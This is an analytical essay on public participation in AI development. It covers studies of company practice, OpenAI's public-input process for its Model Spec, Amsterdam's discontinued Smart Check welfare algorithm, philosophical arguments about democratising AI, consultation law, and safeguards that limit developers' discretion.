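Jauhar and colleagues say that the best way to collate input depends on how competent the participants are, how much time there is, and how detailed the input needs to be. It matters at least as much whether participants can speak and vote freely in front of one another and whether the developers can be trusted with the final decision.

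When they can't, collecting input first is the wrong method, however carefully they do it. If the hospital would make money by selling patients' records to the vendor, it should let the patients decide rather than gather their views and decide for itself. Jauhar and colleagues describe a similar approach in Indian land law, where a 2013 act requires the government to get the consent of 80% of affected families before it acquires land for a private company. This lets the families stop the project, which consultation alone would not.

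Some decisions belong to a legislature, a court or a regulator. Birhane and colleagues are concerned about treating participation as a substitute for legitimate democratic government and regulation. A technology company can ask thousands of people whether the police should use its facial recognition software, but their answers wouldn't give the company the authority to decide.

Developers can also combine methods. The hospital could collect separate input on what goes wrong with the summaries, hold a discussion about possible remedies, and then let an independent patient board choose one. The table gives the conditions that favour each method.

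| Method | Conditions that favour it | Hospital example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect input first, then let developers judge | Power is very unequal, some participants depend on others, useful knowledge is scattered, and developers gain little from any particular answer | Finding out what goes wrong with the summaries | Developers can ignore what they don't like |
| Vote | There are a few clear options, people can vote freely, and they accept the list of voters and the weights | Choosing between two layouts | Whoever words the options can steer the result |
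| Deliberate | People need to learn from one another, there is enough time, and nobody can punish anyone for speaking | Working out how doctors should check the summaries | Confident or high-status speakers can dominate |
| Hand over the decision | Developers stand to gain from one answer, or the question is about rights or whose interests come first | Deciding whether to sell patients' records | The new decision-maker may lack knowledge or be open to capture |

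## What keeps the developers' own judgement in check?

The main objection to collecting input first is that it leaves the hospital free to do what it likes with the answers. The method is meant for groups in which power is very unequal, yet the developers are often the most powerful party. Developers reading submissions in their own office don't have to face people who can answer back, as a vendor speaking at a meeting does.

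For *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) drew on 56 publications and 12 interviews with researchers and practitioners. They found that the owners of participatory AI projects have "unparalleled authority" over how participation works. Besides choosing the participants, project owners usually decided each one's role, how they interacted and whether they had to reach a consensus.

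Participants also seldom find out what happened to their input. In a 2023 review of 80 projects, Delgado and colleagues found that most consulted people only once and just three involved community members throughout. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

A post on the OECD's AI policy website, *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 initiatives that is almost certainly this one. The review is good evidence about published research projects but weaker evidence about ordinary companies, which rarely write papers about how they consulted people.

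### What companies want from participation

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice with company practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UN bodies and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision-making power, and 22 as a way to anticipate risks. Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The table shows some of the reasons respondents gave for involving stakeholders in a system they had worked on.

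| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To understand stakeholders' needs | 58% |
| To understand their concerns | 52% |
| To make the system easier to use | 48% |
| To fit customers' expectations better | 41% |
| To meet legal requirements | 28% |
| To increase public trust | 14% |
| To give agency to the people affected | 11% |

The main purpose in most of the official guidance was therefore one of the least common in practice. The people involved were mostly those who mattered to sales. While 32% of respondents said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public.

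Respondents were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. The evidence is weaker for the public than for the other groups, because 4% of 130 is about five people, too few to show much of a pattern.

The interviews suggest why input goes unused even after a company has collected it. Seven of the ten interviewees said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had reported a serious risk to a vulnerable group, and said management considered only the damage to the company's reputation.

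These numbers are rough because Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, which had no filter for AI practitioners. The interviewees were volunteers, most of whom cared about participation, and they may be harsher than average about their managers. Still, the interviews suggest that the person who reads the patients' answers usually isn't the person who decides what to do about them. Good intentions on the development team can't solve that problem, so a safeguard has to apply to managers too.

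### How input becomes a decision

Before the patients' answers can change the model, somebody has to sort them, translate them into technical terms and weigh them against other considerations. Eriksson and colleagues found this "black box" among urban planners.

Developers can lose an objection even with inclusive sorting, which seems safer than selective sorting because it keeps every comment. Suppose 200 patients reply to the hospital, and 30 don't want a language model to write their discharge summaries at all. The team sorts the replies under accuracy, privacy and layout. It files 12 of the 30 under accuracy because they mention mistakes, 12 under privacy and 6 under layout. All 200 comments are still in the file, but a manager reading the report would see three lists of possible improvements and wouldn't learn that 15% of the patients who replied wanted the project to stop.

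A category for objections to the whole project would solve this problem. More generally, developers could let a few participants check the categories and allow a comment to appear in several.

Translation is harder to check because it takes technical knowledge. Delgado and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a criticism of polling stakeholders and adding up their preferences, which is that researchers still hold the power to turn broad values into specific design choices. If the patients ask the hospital to mark low-confidence statements in the model's summaries, an engineer has to decide how low the confidence must be. At one setting, the model might mark three items in every summary, and doctors would soon ignore the marks. At another, it might mark one item in every 20 summaries and miss most of the mistakes. Both settings fit the patients' request, so the simplest check is to show the patients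 sample summaries at each setting and ask which one they meant.

Some projects replace participants with substitutes. In one project described in the 2021 paper, developers of an educational AI system asked teachers to imagine they were children. Another project, like the Pittsburgh food charity's algorithm, let a model of each participant's preferences vote for them, even if they later changed their mind. Some researchers have gone further and used language models to generate the answers of imaginary users, which leaves no real participants to object if they disagree.

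Language models can also sort and summarise the comments. Whoever writes the instructions then decides what the model looks for, and a different model might produce a different summary. But an outsider can rerun the same instructions on the same comments, or change the instructions and see whether the conclusions change, which isn't possible with a planner's memory of a public meeting. Such checks require the developers to publish the comments and instructions, or at least show them to a reviewer.

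### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports an attempt to improve the document with public input. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, and showed participants four possible responses to each. Three were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models at the time. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the responses, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts, which implies between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings.

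To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure offers limited reassurance. If it counts pairs of responses, two people who ranked at random would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' partly because of that training rather than the Model Spec.

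#### Turning rankings into rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree with participants more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported them.

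The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to consider an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But OpenAI points out that a person can't read everything if there are many more participants.

The automated version also works like a vote in which every patient counts equally, even when some have much more at stake. Suppose 900 of the hospital's patients prefer a short summary without drug warnings, and 100 who take several drugs need the warnings. A rule against warnings matches the preference of 90% of the patients, so a program that selects rules by agreement would adopt it.

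OpenAI's internal reviewers then assessed the proposals, weighing public preferences against product changes already under way, safety policy, practical constraints and risks that the survey couldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially the platform-level rules at the top, so the public had the least influence over those.

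#### What OpenAI adopted and declined

One change that OpenAI adopted clarified its existing rule on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, party or politician.

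LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the models to produce political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched what it already intended, but that it needed to do more research and product work first.

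OpenAI seems right to have refused to allow tailored political content, and its refusal shows what developers' judgement can add. Participants compared responses to one prompt at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless or even helpful. The danger appears only when a campaign sends a different message to each of a million voters, and nobody asked the participants about that. If OpenAI had followed the majority, people outside the survey might have suffered.

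Even so, OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the responses, built the ranker and made the final decision, and it could have refused for a worse reason in the same way. Participants answered without influencing one another, but only after the Model Spec already existed. OpenAI lists as a limitation that it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It did publish the participants' data, an unusually good safeguard because critics can analyse the same answers and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

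In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI has since described such work as a way to "help keep humanity in control". Then, on 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. That reason comes from OpenAI's own work on its models, though public feedback may also have played a part in the change.

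Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI had moved and reworded so much that he first had a separate document made to show the differences. A participant from 2025 who wanted to check whether a change they had asked for was still there would have to make the same comparison, unless OpenAI linked each passage to the input behind it.

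### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam pays social assistance to residents who qualify, and city staff investigate applications that may be inaccurate or unlawful. Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was an algorithm to help staff decide which applications to investigate. The city hoped it would find more unlawful applications, wrongly flag fewer honest applicants, reduce bias and make the reasons for an investigation easier to explain.

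According to the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the team consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on work and income. At the end of 2021, the team explained the algorithm's purpose, the data and factors it used, an analysis of its bias and how it would change city staff's work. The council asked questions, discussed the answers with the team and then deliberated on its own.

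In March 2022 it advised the city to stop using the algorithm. It gave three reasons:

- Some of the variables, such as year of birth, treated people as likelier cheats because of their age, which the council considered discriminatory.
- The city would process a lot of personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

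The team removed variables that might lead to discrimination and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, then continued with the project. The city tested Smart Check on real applications from April to August 2023.

Removing a variable was a sensible answer to the first objection, but not to the other two. The engineers could quickly delete year of birth, but they couldn't put the project under democratic control or decide that catching a few irregular applications wasn't worth the loss of privacy. So the team turned a recommendation to stop into a list of technical improvements. It may have done this in good faith, since its job was to improve the model, but the council had raised a question the team had no authority to settle, and the people with that authority didn't end the project until much later.

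#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the pilot, Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Journalists who later investigated the project were more critical. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the Pulitzer Center reports that the city found the system "still not fair and effective". The accounts may rest on the same figures, because a small pilot can show a difference between men and women that is too uncertain to prove discrimination.

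The team had also asked for advice from Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who followed the project in 2023. He advised the city to end it, because the algorithm inevitably risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned the use of AI on people as vulnerable as applicants for social assistance.

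| Who | When | Position | Power over the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | March 2022 | Stop | Advice only |
| Hans de Zwart | Early November 2023 | Stop | Advice only |
| Alderman Groot Wassink, a member of the city's executive | November 2023 | Stop | Could halt development |
| City council | The following April | Agreed with the alderman | Could confirm or reverse the decision |

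The alderman stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, a condition for going ahead. Before the elected city council agreed, two of its parties asked for an extra technical session on the algorithm's workings and the pilot's results.

The alderman's decision came 20 months after the Participation Council's advice. openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation played a "crucial role", but it is the city's own platform, and the claim is only clearly true of the changes to the variables. De Zwart and the politicians gave reasons similar to the Participation Council's, which could mean that they listened to it or that the problems were obvious to anyone outside the team. Either way, the council saw the problems well before the city accepted them, and real applicants went through the pilot in between.

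The city had some grounds for testing the algorithm, though, because the old method relied on the judgement of staff, who may also have been biased. If the Participation Council had had a veto in 2022, the city would never have learned that the algorithm wrongly flagged fewer people, and it would have kept using the old method on applicants. But to learn this, the city tested the system on people whom its own advisers wanted to protect from it.

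### Whether AI should be democratised

Some philosophers doubt that more participation is the answer to developers' power. Johannes Himmelreich argued in a 2022 paper, *Against "Democratizing AI"*, that participation costs a great deal of money and time and may even lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, summarise his argument as follows:

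1. Democratic participation is worth its costs where an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives, or draws them into a system of cooperation.
2. AI doesn't create new forms of coercion. It is coercive only in sectors that were coercive already, such as government and the courts.
3. The pervasive effects come from the underlying structures of society, and AI doesn't create or extend systems of cooperation.
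4. The case for participation in AI design is therefore weak.

Himmelreich favours a deliberative approach to governing AI and wants to fix the shortcomings of existing democratic institutions rather than add a participatory process to every piece of software.

Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation is expensive and that involving everyone is neither feasible nor desirable, and they would involve representative groups instead. But they reject the second and third steps. Medicine, finance and the courts now depend so heavily on AI that people can't avoid it, and they consider this a kind of coercion even if no single system forces anyone. They also deny that one can separate the effects of AI from those of society, because developers build values into a system when they decide, for instance, what counts as fair.

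Maas and Moreno Inglés's reply about coercion doesn't fully support their position. If people can't avoid AI in general, society has a good reason to put AI in general under democratic control, which Himmelreich could accept. But this doesn't show that the users of a particular music recommender should help design it.

Their argument about arbitrary power is more convincing. They borrow it from a tradition in political philosophy that defines domination as living at the mercy of someone else's will. A benevolent dictator may treat his subjects well, but they have no guarantee that this will continue. Likewise, developers who invite people to take part can exclude them at any moment or choose which of their suggestions matter, so this kind of participation lacks "teeth" even when the developers are generous.

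The comparison with a dictator fits some developers much better than others. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can often use another one, but someone who needs social assistance in Amsterdam has to deal with the city. The two sides would probably agree about Smart Check, since the state already has coercive power in welfare. Both could even cite the outcome as support. An elected council confirmed the end of the project, as Himmelreich might hope, but only after a participatory body with no binding power had failed to stop it.

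Maas and Moreno Inglés think the law should require every development team to include an independent person or body trained in stakeholder participation. This party would suggest whom to involve and check that the developers took the input seriously. Developers would have to disclose what they heard and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. The law wouldn't list which stakeholders to invite, because even two hospitals in one country may work too differently for a single list.

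They don't settle who would appoint and pay the independent party, which matters because a company that can choose and dismiss its own checker will tend to choose an agreeable one. They also argue that no procedure will go far enough while a few corporations own the computing power and data, and suggest exploring other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives. They may be right, but a hospital that has to decide about its summaries next month can't wait for ownership to change.

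### Consultation law in England and the EU

English law already gives consultation some teeth when a public body runs it. In 1985, in a case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, the High Court accepted four rules that lawyers call the Gunning principles, after the claimant:

1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for its proposals to let people consider them and respond intelligently.
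3. It must give people enough time.
4. It must conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides.

A court can overturn a decision that breaks these rules. The UK Supreme Court endorsed them in a 2014 case about the London borough of Haringey's consultation with residents on cuts to council tax support. The court found the consultation unfair because Haringey hadn't told residents about other ways to cover the shortfall, or why it had rejected them.

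A public hospital would breach the first principle if it signed a contract for a language model and only then consulted its patients, provided it had a duty to consult or had chosen to do so. The Haringey ruling suggests that the hospital should also mention the option of having doctors write the summaries. But the principles protect only the procedure, so a public body can consider an objection conscientiously and still reject it. Amsterdam's team might well have passed this test. The principles also don't normally apply to a private company like OpenAI.

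EU law provides less of a check. The passages that Maas and Moreno Inglés quote from the AI Act as adopted in 2024 don't require stakeholder involvement, although the OECD post says that the Act does. Under recital 65, companies that provide a high-risk system should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant" as they choose measures against its risks. Under recital 96, organisations that use such a system "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess its impact. Recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties by themselves, and even this wording leaves the choice to the company.

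Under a purely voluntary approach, companies can also gain by opting out. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare it to voluntary ethics guidelines, under which each company does better by not joining in, even though everyone would be better off if all companies cooperated. A company that drops a profitable feature because participants objected loses revenue, while a rival that never asked keeps its revenue, whereas a legal duty would apply to both.

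### Safeguards that developers can adopt

Even when the law doesn't require it, developers can limit their own discretion, and a public body that commissions a system can write those limits into the contract.

Developers can start by deciding, before they read any input, what would change their minds. Suppose a hospital announces that it will pause its AI summarization model if doctors find more than 5 serious mistakes in 1,000 summaries. If they find 8, it has to pause the model. Without a limit set in advance, the hospital could look at the same 8 mistakes and decide that 10 would have been acceptable.

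The limit should also say what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for small groups. By a common rule of thumb, if doctors check n summaries and find no mistakes, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n. For 300 summaries, that is:

3 / 300 = 1%

If only 30 of those summaries belong to patients who speak little English, the upper limit for that group is:

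3 / 30 = 10%

So the hospital might have no evidence of a problem for these patients and still be unable to rule out a serious one. In Amsterdam, the developers had to show that the algorithm prevented discrimination, so an inconclusive result counted against it. If the city had required proof of discrimination before stopping, the project could have continued after the same pilot. Amsterdam's condition was arguably too strict, since nobody can be certain of preventing discrimination and the city's staff would presumably fail the same test. A fairer condition would compare the algorithm with the method it replaces.

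A public log lets contributors follow their own input. The hospital could give each patient a reference number, and publish how it classified each comment and what it did about it, leaving out anything that might identify someone. An independent person could also pick 50 submissions at random and trace each one to a decision. If the hospital had lost or misread 10% of the submissions, the chance of finding at least one of them would be:

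1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

If it had lost only 1%, the chance would be much smaller:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395

Random checks can therefore expose a careless process, but they are likely to miss a single lost warning from a night nurse. She can discover that it is missing if she can look up her own number.

Amsterdam had a simpler public log. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, gives Smart Check's purpose and status and names the assessments the city carried out. Journalists learned far more from a public records request, which gave them several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. A private company usually has no duty to answer such a request, so it would have to promise this kind of access in advance.

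Developers should also give written reasons for rejecting input, but reasons are easy to produce. Love found that US agencies often cited comments they didn't follow, and a language model can now write 20,000 courteous replies overnight. A reason is useful if somebody could show it to be wrong. Patients learn nothing from "We carefully considered your concerns about checking." But if the hospital writes that checking every summary would take 40 hours of doctors' time a week, a doctor can dispute the figure, and the hospital will have to reconsider if the true number is 10. OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content partly meets this standard, because researchers can study whether such targeting works.

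Outside review helps most when the reviewer reports to somebody who can overrule the developers. The Smart Check team asked De Zwart for advice, which might have made him reluctant to criticise it, but he also presented his recommendation to the city and its elected council. If he had reported only to the team, it could have responded as it did to the Participation Council's advice, by removing a few more variables. A hospital could have its reviewer report to the governing board and guarantee in the contract that the reviewer may publish.

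None of these measures obliges developers to accept an answer they dislike. That requires giving someone else binding power over at least part of the decision, though not necessarily a veto over the whole project. For example, the hospital's patient board could have the power to pause the model for 30 days. The hospital would have to answer the patient board's objections in writing during that time, and the governing board could then decide whether to resume. The hospital would want to avoid a pause, so it has a reason to take objections seriously beforehand. A pause also does less damage than a veto if the patient board is mistaken or the vendor has won over some of its members.

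Such powers matter most after launch, when developers retrain a system, extend it to new uses and feel less need to ask anyone. The OECD post describes a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi, which its designers consider an early experiment. Community councils are meant to oversee its data practices, model updates and deployment decisions. Travel, translation and payment for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows, and communities can decide too slowly for an emergency. The designers also warn that some decisions only seem urgent to the technical staff.

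A body with binding powers also has to last as long as the system it oversees, and it needs funding that the developers can't withdraw. Amsterdam's Participation Council had no binding powers, and it ceased to exist in 2024, the same year the city council confirmed that Smart Check would not return.
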